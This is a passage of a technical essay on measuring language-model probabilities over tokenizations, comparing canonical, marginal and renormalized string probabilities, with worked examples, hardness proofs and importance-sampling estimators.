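# Token-level and string-level likelihood in measuring what language models know

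## Tokens, strings and the probability of a text

Large language models are computer programs that assign probabilities to text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe one as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it and writes by sampling from those predictions. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single letter. There are usually many ways to split the same text into tokens, and the model assigns each one a probability. The usual way to measure the probability of a text is to score only the split that the model's own software produces. The alternative is to add up the probabilities of all the splits.

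The choice matters because researchers use these probabilities in at least four kinds of measurement as evidence of what a model has learned. In a memorization test, they give a model the start of a passage from its training data and calculate how likely it is to produce the rest. In a knowledge test, they ask questions, often multiple-choice, and may take the answer with the highest probability as the model's. In a calibration study, they compare the confidence attached to a model's answers with how often those answers are right. In a perplexity check, they measure how badly a model predicts texts on a dangerous subject, and take bad prediction as a sign that the model lacks knowledge of that subject.

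### How a tokenizer cuts text

The tokenizer turns text into tokens before the model processes it, and the vocabulary is the full list of available tokens. *Words and Tokens*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the size of real vocabularies as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

Most large models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding (BPE). Philip Gage published the original method in 1994 as a way to compress data. It repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighboring bytes with a single unused byte. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to machine translation. Translation systems of the time had fixed lists of 30,000 to 50,000 words and fell back on a dictionary for anything else. With BPE, a system could build an unfamiliar word from familiar pieces, such as "lower" from "low" and "er". Vieira, Liu and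 colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, list GPT-2 through GPT-4o, the Llama models and the early Claude models among the models that use BPE.

*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives an example vocabulary of six tokens: a, b, c, ab, ca and cab. BPE could produce this vocabulary from a training text in which the word "cab" occurs five times, "ab" three times and "ca" twice. The algorithm starts with single letters and counts adjacent pairs. The pair a, b occurs eight times and the pair c, a seven times, so the algorithm merges a and b into a new token, ab, and rewrites the text with it. Each of the five copies of "cab" is now c followed by ab. That pair is more frequent than c followed by a, which now occurs only twice, so the second merge creates cab. The third merge creates ca, which completes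 the vocabulary.

To tokenize a new text, the encoder splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order the algorithm learned them. The string "cab" starts as c, a, b. The rule for ab turns it into c, ab, and the rule for cab turns that into the single token cab. The sequence of tokens that the tokenizer always produces for a string is its canonical tokenization. Any other sequence that spells the same string, such as ca+b, is a non-canonical tokenization.

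The order of the rules affects the result. If the rule for ca came first, the encoder would turn c, a, b into ca, b and stop, because no rule joins ca to b. Real tokenizers produce results like this, which can look odd. Vieira and colleagues show that GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into T+hing rather than Th+ing. It splits the made-up word "Thinging" into T+hing+ing, although Th+inging would take only two tokens. The canonical tokenization need not be the shortest one or the one a linguist would choose.

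Most tokenizers first break the text at spaces and punctuation, usually leaving each space attached to the word after it, and only then run the merges inside the pieces. A word's tokens can therefore depend on its position. In an example from *Words and Tokens*, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence into Any+how, but has a single token for "anyhow" after a space. Modern tokenizers also usually start from bytes rather than letters. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that contains all of them can represent any text.

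### The probability of a token sequence and of a string

Models of this kind are autoregressive, which means that they produce a text from left to right, one token at a time, with each prediction depending on all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole sequence of tokens follows from the chain rule of probability:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here P(t₂ | t₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. Suppose a model with the six-token vocabulary begins a text with cab at probability 0.60, with c at 0.10 and with ca at 0.05. The remaining 0.25 goes to tokens that cannot begin the string "cab". Real models also assign a probability to ending the text, using a special end-of-text token. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the text is certain to end after these three letters. The string "cab" has four tokenizations.

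| Tokenization | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| cab (canonical) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ca+b | 0.05 × 0.4 | 0.02 |
| c+ab | 0.10 × 0.3 | 0.03 |
| c+a+b | 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.01 |
| All four | | 0.66 |

The canonical probability of a string is the probability that the model gives to its canonical tokenization, here 0.60. The marginal probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations, here 0.66. ("Marginal" is the statistical term for a probability obtained by summing over a detail one does not care about, in this case how the string is divided into tokens.) In a hundred runs, we would expect this model to produce "cab" about 66 times, about 60 times as one token and about six times as several tokens that display the same text.

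The canonical score is so common that it is often called the text's probability. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, objected that a model scores only sequences of tokens, never the text directly, and argued that evaluators should report the marginal probability, which is the sum over all tokenizations of the text. Which quantity should be called the text's probability is still disputed. The canonical probability can never exceed the marginal, because it is one of the terms in the sum and none of the other terms is negative.

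The distance between them on a logarithmic scale is the marginal gap:

marginal gap = log(marginal probability) − log(canonical probability)

For "cab" the gap is log₂(0.66 / 0.60) = log₂(1.1), or about 0.14 bits. The gap depends only on the canonical tokenization's share of the string's total probability, which here is 0.60 / 0.66, or about 91%. If the share were one half, the gap would be exactly one bit, however likely the string was.

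### Why non-canonical tokenizations get any probability

Developers normally tokenize all the training text before training. The training data then contains only T+hing, never Th+ing, so one might expect the model to give Th+ing a probability of zero.

A language model cannot give a token a probability of exactly zero, because of how it computes probabilities. The network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, which may be any real number. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, four candidate words with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 get probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the last score were −20 instead, its probability would fall to about 3 in 10 billion, but not to zero, since e raised to any finite power is positive. Training lowers the scores of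 tokens that do not come next in the data, but no finite amount of training lowers a score to minus infinity. Apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, every sequence of tokens therefore has some probability, and the marginal gap is above zero for every string with more than one tokenization.

Training on canonical text usually keeps these probabilities low. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) attributes the concentration of probability on canonical tokenizations to this training. Some developers instead use BPE dropout, in which the tokenizer randomly skips merges during training, so the same word is split into tokens in several ways. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, expect models trained this way to put more probability on non-canonical tokenizations.

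### How many tokenizations a string has

Small probabilities can add up if there are enough of them, and the number of tokenizations grows very fast with the length of the string. A string of n characters can be cut in n − 1 places. If the vocabulary contained every possible piece, any combination of cuts would be allowed, giving 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations. The string "cab" reaches that maximum, with 2² = 4. Real vocabularies lack most long pieces, but the growth is still exponential. Vieira and colleagues count hundreds of tokenizations for the string "Hello, world". The one-paragraph abstract of Geh and colleagues' paper has more than 10²⁶⁷ with Llama 2's vocabulary.

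The tokenizations of a string can be counted without listing them. Geh and colleagues draw the string as a row of positions and connect two positions wherever a token spans the text between them, so that each path from start to end is one tokenization. They then count the paths from left to right. In "cab", there is one way to reach the point after "c". There are two ways to reach the point after "ca": "c" followed by "a", or "ca" as a single token. The end can be reached by adding "b" to either of those two, adding "ab" to "c", or using "cab" as a single token, which makes four tokenizations. The amount of computation grows with the number of connections rather than the number of paths.

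Adding up the probabilities is much harder than counting, because the probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. In the example, b has a probability of 0.4 after ca and 0.5 after c+a, though both spell the same letters.

### Log-likelihood, bits per character and perplexity

The probability of a long text is a product of many numbers below one and soon becomes too small to handle. Researchers therefore work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum:

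log P(t₁, …, tₙ) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Log-likelihoods in base 2 are measured in bits. The canonical log-likelihood of "cab" is log₂(0.60), or −0.74 bits, and the marginal log-likelihood is log₂(0.66), or −0.60 bits. A value closer to zero means a more probable text.

A text's log-likelihood falls as the text gets longer, so comparisons between texts need an average. Bits per character is the negative log₂ probability of a text divided by its length in characters. For "cab" it is 0.74 / 3 = 0.246 with the canonical probability and 0.60 / 3 = 0.200 with the marginal. Bits per byte divides by the length in bytes instead. The two are nearly equal for plain English text, because the common encoding UTF-8 stores each basic Latin letter in one byte. UTF-8 uses three bytes for most Chinese characters, so for Chinese text bits per character is about three times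 bits per byte.

Perplexity averages over tokens instead. It is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, which comes to the same as

perplexity = P(t₁, …, tₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The canonical tokenization of "cab" is one token with probability 0.60, so its perplexity is 1 / 0.60, or 1.67.

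A well-known weakness of perplexity is that it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. Suppose that another model, with a tokenizer that cuts "cab" into three letters, also gives the string a canonical probability of 0.60. Its perplexity is 0.60^(−1/3), or 1.19. The two models find the text equally probable, yet the second looks much better. Jurafsky and Martin advise using perplexity only to compare models that share a tokenizer. The formula also doesn't fit the marginal probability, which adds up sequences of one, two and three tokens, so there is no single n to divide by. Marginal perplexity therefore has to be stated in another unit. Per character, the marginal perplexity of "cab" is 0.66^(−1/3), or 1.15.

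Many researchers use bits per byte for this reason. To convert from per-token results, *Byte Language Models* (2026) takes the average loss per token (the negative natural logarithm of the probability), divides it by ln 2 to get bits, and multiplies by the number of tokens over the number of bytes. For "cab" the loss is 0.511, and 0.511 / 0.693 × 1/3 gives 0.246 again.

*Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of what makes a good tokenizer, calls bits per byte directly comparable across tokenizers because the byte count is a property of the raw text. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) lists the claim that bits per byte does not depend on the tokenizer as a myth, and quotes several publications that make it. The byte count in the denominator is independent of the tokenizer, but the numerator is usually computed from the canonical probability, which is not. For example, a model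 could give 0.65 to the token cab and 0.01 to the other three tokenizations together. It would produce the string "cab" 66% of the time, exactly as often as the model in the table, but its canonical score would be 0.207 bits per byte, compared with 0.246 for the model in the table.

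## Three candidates for the probability of a string

Vieira and colleagues define a third quantity as an alternative to the canonical and marginal probabilities. They regard non-canonical output as a mistake that models should be unable to make, so they keep only the canonical probabilities and scale them up to add to 1.

### Why canonical probabilities can add up to less than one

A model writes exactly one string each time it runs, so the probabilities of all possible strings should add up to 1. Marginal probabilities do, but canonical probabilities add up to less than 1 because they leave out every run in which the model writes a non-canonical sequence. Their total is the probability that a run produces a canonical sequence, which Vieira and colleagues call the canonicality rate and write as Z.

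The six-token model writes "cab" with a canonical probability of 0.60 and a marginal probability of 0.66. Suppose it also writes "ab" as a single token with probability 0.15 and as a+b with probability 0.10. All other strings have the remaining probability of 0.09, of which 0.05 is on canonical sequences.

| String | Canonical | Marginal | Renormalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| cab | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
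| ab | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Here Z is 0.80. The last column divides each canonical probability by it:

renormalized probability = canonical probability / Z

The result is the probability of a string given that the model has produced a canonical sequence. Running the model and discarding any output whose tokens aren't canonical would produce text with exactly these probabilities. Out of a hundred runs of the example model, about 80 outputs would remain, and 60 of those, or 75%, would be "cab".

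Since Z is the same for every string, renormalizing multiplies every score by the same factor and doesn't change their order. "Cab" is four times as probable as "ab" in both the canonical and the renormalized columns. In the marginal column it is only 2.6 times as probable, because "ab" gets more of its probability from its second tokenization. Renormalizing adds −log₂ Z to every string's log-likelihood, or 0.32 bits in the example.

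A string's renormalized probability is higher than its marginal probability when the canonical tokenization's share of the string's total probability is greater than Z, and lower when it is smaller. That share is 91% for "cab" and 60% for "ab". Z lies between the two, so the renormalized probability is above the marginal for "cab" and below it for "ab".

The correction is sure to preserve the order only for whole strings scored by one model. Two models have different values of Z, so the correction can change how they compare on the same text. It can also change how strings rank by bits per character, because it changes every string's total by the same number of bits, which makes more difference per character in a short string. If the text is unfinished, as when a researcher scores the first few words of a longer answer, the correction also depends on how likely the model is to keep to canonical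 tokens afterwards, which varies with the beginning.

Vieira and colleagues estimated Z for three sizes of GPT-2 and three Llama models, using 2,000 samples for each. Renormalizing lowered the negative log-probability of a text by between 0.8 and 2.0 bits, which means that roughly 25% to 57% of these models' complete outputs would be canonical from start to finish. The share is this low because outputs can run to hundreds of tokens and a single non-canonical split anywhere disqualifies one. The effect on scores is small. An average string from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, had a negative log-probability of 160 to 200 bits under these models, so the correction was about 1% or less.

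Throwing away most of a model's output wastes computation, so Vieira and colleagues also tried a "local" method that needs less. It blocks any token that would make the sequence non-canonical and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens, which changes the ratios between strings. In the example, the local method would block b after a. The 0.10 probability of producing "ab" as a+b would go to other strings beginning with a, while "cab" would stay at 0.60 instead of rising to 0.75. The global method (dividing by Z) predicted the text better for all six models on the Penn Treebank, but the local method did better for five of the six on a set of Wikipedia articles. Vieira and colleagues still consider the global method correct in principle because only it preserves the ratios.

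### The case for the marginal

The argument for the marginal probability starts from the fact that a reader sees only a string, not how the model divided it into tokens. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an open model translated a sentence about a Brazilian river into German twice. The translations were identical, but the first used 26 tokens and the second 28 because the model split two words differently. A customer paying by the token would have paid 7.7% more for the second. For anyone interested in what the model wrote, the two runs had the same result.

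Running a model gives every string a definite probability, the marginal. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) derives it by treating the joining of tokens into text as a map from token sequences to strings. The tokenizer's rules for splitting text don't affect the marginal, because generating text doesn't involve splitting it.

The probability that a model outputs a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it. If a company says that its model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of writing out a certain password, that chance must include runs that spell the password with unusual tokens.

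Such runs also happen outside of small research models. Chatzi and colleagues tested commercial models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families along with open Llama and Qwen models. They asked the models to translate, spell-check or rephrase short Wikipedia texts, ran each prompt 100 times, and looked for pairs of outputs with identical text but different numbers of tokens. With German outputs, every model except Gemini produced such pairs in at least one of the three tasks, and Gemini produced a few non-canonical outputs as well. The price difference between two copies of the same text reached 15%. For one of the GPT models, at least 7% of the prompts in Turkish and Swahili produced identical texts at different prices. These figures understate how often the split varies because they leave out different splits with the same number of tokens, which cost the same.

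The argument assumes that the system samples tokens from the model's own probabilities. Many systems alter those probabilities first, for example by always taking the most probable token, so the marginal calculated from the unaltered model no longer describes their output. If a provider blocked all non-canonical output by the global method, the renormalized probability would be the right one for its product.

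The canonical score has a further problem when a tokenizer alters text before splitting it. Gastaldi and colleagues point out that many tokenizers lowercase text, strip accents or tidy up spaces. "Café" and "cafe" could then have the same canonical tokenization, so the score for "Café" would be the probability of tokens that always decode to "cafe". The marginal avoids this problem because it counts only token sequences that decode to the string being scored.

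Psycholinguists also use string probabilities. They test theories of reading by comparing how long people look at a stretch of text with how improbable it is under a language model. These stretches often begin or end in the middle of a token. Giulianelli, DuSell and Malagutti (2024), in *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, argue that researchers should first convert the model into one that gives probabilities to characters, by summing over tokenizations at least approximately. They can then compute the probability of any stretch.

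Cao and Rimell argue in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* that a canonical score measures both how well the model predicts text and how well the tokenizer split it. The tokenizer may split an unfamiliar word badly, and the model then gets a poor score because of that split. Summing over all the splits gives a marginal score that doesn't depend on the one split the tokenizer produced. Cao and Rimell conclude that the marginal is a better indicator of the quality of the model itself.

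The marginal doesn't depend on which split is chosen at scoring time, but it still depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary. Imagine two untrained models that give equal probability to every option at every step. One has the tokens a, b and c, and the other also has ca, ab and cab. Either can end the text at any step. The first model has four options at each step and needs four steps to write "cab" and stop, so the probability is (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%. The second has seven options, and its four ways of writing "cab" add up to 2.7%. Without any training, the second model assigns the string almost seven times the probability, because its vocabulary already reflects how common "cab" is.

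Ideally, a metric would give the best score only to the true distribution of text, give the same score to any two systems that assign every text the same probability, and give all untrained models the same score. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* proves that no metric has all three properties if the untrained models make different predictions, as the two above do. The log of the marginal probability has the first two, so it cannot have the third. It measures how well the model and its vocabulary together predict text, so Cao and Rimell's separation of model from tokenizer is only partial.

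### The case against, and the replies

Opponents of the marginal can argue that the model has learned to maximize the canonical score, because training raises the probability of canonical sequences. On this view, the probability of other tokenizations is an unintended leftover, and a researcher who wants to know how well training worked should look at the canonical score.

That is a good reason to use the canonical score to study training. The score is less informative about a model's output, which can include things that no one trained it to produce. It is also becoming less accurate as a description of training, because many models now go through reinforcement learning, in which they learn from rewards for text they generate. If the system saves this text as a plain string and tokenizes it again, the tokens may differ from the ones the model generated. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization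 Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) discusses this "retokenization drift". One cause is that a string has more than one tokenization. Some systems avoid the drift by keeping the original tokens. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes software for training AI agents with reinforcement learning that passes the sampled tokens to the trainer unchanged, so a model that samples a non-canonical sequence trains on that sequence.

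Another objection is that a model in ordinary use receives canonical tokens, because the software converts each typed question into them. A test of how the model would handle other tokenizations may therefore seem to be about a situation that never arises.

But an evaluator who scores a text is usually asking how likely the model is to write it, and the model's own output need not be canonical. That output can also become input. In a long task the model reads back what it wrote earlier, and in ProRL Agent's training runs those earlier turns keep their original tokens, while the software tokenizes only new messages. The objection is stronger for the text of the question. If a system always tokenizes the question canonically, there is no reason to average over other ways of splitting it, and the sum should cover only the answer. (When the question ends in the middle of what would have been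 one token, the two are harder to separate.)

The most serious objection is that non-canonical probability is error. Vieira and colleagues call it "erroneous" because such sequences would never appear in training text, however much there was, and "wasteful" because the probability could have gone to sequences that do occur. Gastaldi and colleagues call the ambiguity "spurious" and describe it as a side effect of estimation, caused partly by softmax and partly by training never reaching a perfect fit.

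Vieira and colleagues give a proof that supports this view. If real text is always canonical once tokenized, renormalizing always brings the model closer to the true distribution, however good or bad the model was to begin with. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions, falls by exactly −log Z. Chatzi and colleagues prove a similar result for their own method of blocking non-canonical tokens during generation. In their tests, models with and without the method did about equally well on ordinary language tasks and ran at about the same speed. If deleting the non-canonical probability gives a better model, it seems odd to credit the original model with that probability.

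But the original model is the one in use. Its non-canonical output reaches users unless someone blocks it, so a measurement that excludes this output describes an improved model that nobody has deployed. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model will reveal a secret has to include the times it does so with a non-canonical tokenization, even if that tokenization is a mistake.

The kind of mistake also matters. A model that writes ca+b has put the right letters in the right order, even though its tokenizer would never have chosen those tokens. Geh and colleagues agree that the canonical probability is usually very close to the marginal, but they report a significant signal in non-canonical tokenizations, which one would not expect if they were only noise. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing canonical tokens could have drawbacks. It might most affect rare or unconventional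 spellings, which models may be less certain how to split, and it might make models less robust to noisy or hostile input.

Finally, a practical objection is that summing over tokenizations takes a lot of computation and seldom changes the result much. Chirkova and colleagues found that it changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, and *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* calls the canonical tokenization a reasonable approximation. This objection is about convenience, since the marginal remains the target and the canonical score is a way to approximate it with less computation.

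These disagreements all arise because real models are imperfect. A model that matched the tokenized text exactly would give no probability to non-canonical sequences, so Z would be 1 and the three quantities would be equal. For the models we have, I think the choice of quantity should depend on the claim being made. The marginal fits the claim that a model will write a text with probability p, the canonical score fits the claim that it predicts tokenized text well, and the renormalized score fits the claim that it would write the text if we blocked all non-canonical output.

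### Output probability is not knowledge

Even the right output probability may be a poor guide to what a model knows. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why in the case of grammar. They treat a string as the expression of a message, which may come out grammatically or with errors:

P(string) = sum over messages and outcomes of P(message) × P(outcome | message) × P(string | message, outcome)

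Here the outcome is either "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", but a string can be improbable either because it breaks a rule or because few people would want to say it. "Cordelia went to the store" is as grammatical as "He went to the store", but a good model should give it a lower probability because Cordelia is a rare name. An unusual message can even make a grammatical string less probable than an ungrammatical one. GPT-2 gives a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly talk about one moon.

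Hu and colleagues therefore compare two sentences that express nearly the same message, only one of which is grammatical, so that the probability of the message roughly cancels out. They tested their account on 280,000 such pairs in English and Chinese. As they had predicted, the two sentences in a pair tended to be probable or improbable together, and the difference in their probabilities correlated with the difference in how acceptable people found them. When they ignored the pairing, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly.

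Tests of factual knowledge face the same problem. A true sentence about an obscure enzyme may be far less probable than a false one about a film star, and that tells us little about whether the model knows any biochemistry. For a question with a fixed set of possible answers, *Tokenizer Myths* splits the surprisal of the correct answer, in bits, into three terms. The format term is the surprisal of giving one of the listed answers. The decision term, the only one about knowing the answer, is the surprisal of choosing the correct one. The rendering term is the surprisal of wording it exactly as the evaluator expects.

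If we define these terms with marginal probabilities, the canonical score has a fourth, the marginal gap. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia. It names one of four listed cities with probability 0.5, and when it does, it picks Canberra with probability 0.8. It words the answer as the evaluator expects with probability 0.25, and splits that wording into the canonical tokens with probability 0.9.

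| Term | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Decision | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Rendering | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Marginal gap | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Canonical score | 0.09 | 3.47 |

The model chooses the right city four times out of five, but a canonical probability of 9% suggests that it doesn't know the answer. Switching to the marginal, which sums over tokenizations, raises the figure only to 10%, because most of the gap comes from format and rendering, which the sum doesn't account for.

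The format term is large in practice. *Tokenizer Myths* calculates the terms for an untrained model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. For a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens, the correct answers averaged about 135 bits, with 95.5 from the format term and 40.0 from the decision term. The rendering term was zero because each answer had only one accepted wording. The paper also compares 49 trained models with various tokenizers on four benchmarks. In all sixteen comparisons, the format term accounted for more of the difference between tokenizers than the decision term did.

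### Bias that enters during training

So far the model has been fixed and the question has been which of its probabilities to count. The tokenizer also affects what those probabilities are, because it determines how the model sees each word during training. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model learns to predict it in one step. If not, the model has to learn to predict he and then llo. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, set out to measure how much difference this makes to the probability of the same five letters. (Other researchers use "tokenization bias" for a separate problem, which arises when a prompt ends partway through a token.)

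Tokenizers choose their tokens largely by frequency, and models predict frequent words more easily anyway, so simply comparing words inside and outside the vocabulary would be misleading. Training a second model for every word of interest would take too much compute. Lesci and colleagues instead used regression discontinuity, a method from economics. For example, a school might give a scholarship to everyone who scores at least 80 on an exam. Students who scored 79 and 80 are much alike, so if their later results differ sharply, the scholarship is the likely reason.

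BPE has a similar cutoff, because it stops adding tokens when the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance. Lesci and colleagues ran the algorithm past that point to see which tokens it would have added next. They then took a window of 5,000 tokens around the cutoff, measured the average log-probability the model gave to each token's characters, and fitted a line that could jump at the cutoff. The size of the jump estimates the effect of being in the vocabulary, assuming nothing else changes abruptly at that point.

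In a model with 57 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for those just outside. These are natural logarithms, so the difference of 2.88 means that being in the vocabulary made a string about 17 times as probable. The estimate was unstable with windows of fewer than 500 tokens but stable with at least 1,000 on each side of the vocabulary cutoff.

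The effect was smaller in larger models, though it differed little between 340 million and 850 million parameters. At 850 million it was about 1, which makes a string 2.7 times as probable. The effect did not shrink steadily during training. In the small model it fell sharply over the first 2,000 steps and then slowly grew, even as the model's predictions improved. This was surprising because Lesci and colleagues prove that a perfect model would show no effect. They trained only fairly small models, mostly on English. Today's leading models are far larger, and the strength of the effect in them is still unknown.

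Summing over tokenizations cannot undo this bias, because the probabilities of all the splits come from a model that learned the string in pieces. If the canonical split holds 90% of the string's probability, the sum raises the score by a factor of 1.1. To make up for a factor of 17, the canonical split would have to hold only about 6%. A comparison between two models can therefore be unfair even when it uses only marginal probabilities. If a toxin's name is one token for one model and three tokens for another, the first may assign it a higher probability even if it has learned nothing more about the toxin.

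## Estimating a sum over every tokenization

Computing a text's canonical probability takes one run of the model. Its marginal probability is a sum over every tokenization, and even a single paragraph has far too many terms to add up one by one. Researchers estimate the sum instead, and some of their estimates have been badly wrong.

### Why counting is easy and adding is hard

The earlier diagram for counting the tokenizations of "cab" is a lattice. Geh and colleagues use a version called a decision diagram. Each connection stands for one token, and paths share connections, which keeps the lattice small. If no token is longer than 16 characters, the lattice for a 1,000-character string has at most 16,000 connections, however many paths it contains.

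If each token had a fixed probability regardless of context, the lattice would give the sum as easily as it gives the count. The unigram tokenizer, an alternative to BPE, makes this assumption. *What Language is This?* (2026) explains that this tokenizer treats a string as a series of independently drawn tokens, and the string's probability as the sum over all its tokenizations. Suppose it gives "cab" a probability of 0.30, "c" and "ab" 0.20 each, and "a", "b" and "ca" 0.10 each. The total probability of the paths that reach the point after "c" is 0.20. For the point after "ca", it is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.12. For the end of the string, it is 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.12 × 0.10, or 0.352, which is the sum over all four tokenizations. A long string has far too many paths to list, but the same procedure sums over them in a few thousand steps.

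The procedure works because it can merge paths. It keeps a single total for "ca", 0.12, whether the text was tokenized as ca or c+a. A language model doesn't allow this merging, since b is more probable after c+a than after ca. If each token depended only on the one before it, keeping a separate total for each possible last token would be enough. But an autoregressive model's prediction depends on the whole path, so every path needs its own total, which again requires listing them all.

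A better diagram is unlikely to help, because Geh and colleagues proved that the underlying problems are hard. They first showed that deciding whether any tokenization of a string has a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions are quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, because a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. ("Fast" means in polynomial time, where the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) They then showed that computing the marginal probability is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

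Both proofs start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins up to three variables or their negations with "or". Geh and colleagues write a string with one "abc" for each variable, followed by one "d" for each clause. Their vocabulary is a, ab, bc, c and d, so each "abc" splits either into a+bc, which stands for true, or into ab+c, which stands for false. Each tokenization of the string therefore assigns true or false to every variable.

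Next they define a language model that gives all these splits the same probability, and gives each d a probability of 0.9 if the earlier splits satisfy its clause and 0.025 if they don't. A tokenization's probability stays above the threshold only if the tokenization satisfies every clause, so anyone who could tell whether such a tokenization exists could solve 3-SAT.

For the marginal, they move the two probabilities close to 1 and 0, so that the number of solutions can be recovered from the sum. For example, the single clause "x or y" gives the string "abcabcd". In their model, each split of "abc" has probability 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405, so each pair of splits, which represents one assignment of x and y, has probability 0.405² ≈ 0.164. Suppose the final d has probability 0.94 when the clause holds and 0.06 when it fails. Three of the four assignments satisfy the clause, so the marginal is 0.164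 × (3 × 0.94 + 0.06) ≈ 0.472. Dividing by 0.164 gives 2.88, which rounds to three, the number of solutions.

A polynomial-time method for computing marginals would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which no known method does. The theorems do not show that the sum takes exponential time. They also cover only the worst case, because the proofs allow a language model to have any next-token probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, including ones designed to encode a logic puzzle. The sum may be much easier to compute for models trained on ordinary text. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), which studies companies that bill by the token, proves that finding an output's longest tokenization with probability above a threshold is also NP-hard.

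For short strings, an exact search can sometimes find the likeliest tokenization. Geh and colleagues abandon a path as soon as its probability falls below that of the canonical tokenization, since further tokens can only lower it. For "cab", the canonical probability is 0.60. The other possible first tokens, c at 0.10 and ca at 0.05, are already below it, so the search ends at once. On longer strings the canonical probability is tiny, and far more paths stay above it. Search time grew exponentially with string length, and Geh and colleagues capped each search at an hour.

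### Importance sampling

One way to estimate a marginal probability is to run the model many times and count how often the string appears. This works for "cab" but not for a typical sentence, whose probability may be one in 2¹⁶⁰.

Importance sampling avoids the waste by drawing only tokenizations of the string in question and then correcting for having done so. It needs a second distribution over those tokenizations, called the proposal and written Q. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by Q(T) changes nothing:

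P(string) = sum over T of P(T) = sum over T of Q(T) × [P(T) / Q(T)]

The right-hand side is the average value of P(T) / Q(T) when T is drawn from Q. To estimate it, the researcher draws some tokenizations from Q, divides the language model's probability for each by Q's probability for it, and averages these ratios, which are called weights. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true sum, as long as Q gives some probability to every tokenization that the model could produce.

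The estimates can still vary widely. If Q picks each of the four tokenizations of "cab" a quarter of the time, the weights are four times the model's probabilities: 2.40, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.04. They average 0.66, the correct marginal, but none of them is close to it.

The ideal proposal would pick each tokenization with probability equal to its share of the marginal, for example cab 0.60 / 0.66 of the time. Every weight would then be 0.66 and, as Chirkova and colleagues point out, a single draw would be enough. But computing those shares requires already knowing the marginal, so a usable proposal has to approximate them.

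### Three proposals

Cao and Rimell trained their language models with a unigram tokenizer, which assigns probabilities to different splits, and used those probabilities as their proposal. The lattice makes it easy to sample from them exactly. With the unigram probabilities above, the proposal picks cab with probability 0.30 / 0.352, or 85%. The language model scores only the tokenizations drawn.

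The weakness of this proposal is that the tokenizer ignores context and assigns different probabilities to splits than the model does. In the example, it picks c+ab 11% of the time, although that split accounts for only 4.5% of the marginal probability. Cao and Rimell found that the mismatch mattered a great deal for repeated words. Their models predicted a repeated word well if it was split the same way as before and very badly if it wasn't, but the tokenizer splits each occurrence independently. They therefore tried a version that chooses one split per word and keeps it throughout a document. This version estimates only part of the sum, because it can never draw a tokenization that splits the same word in two ways.

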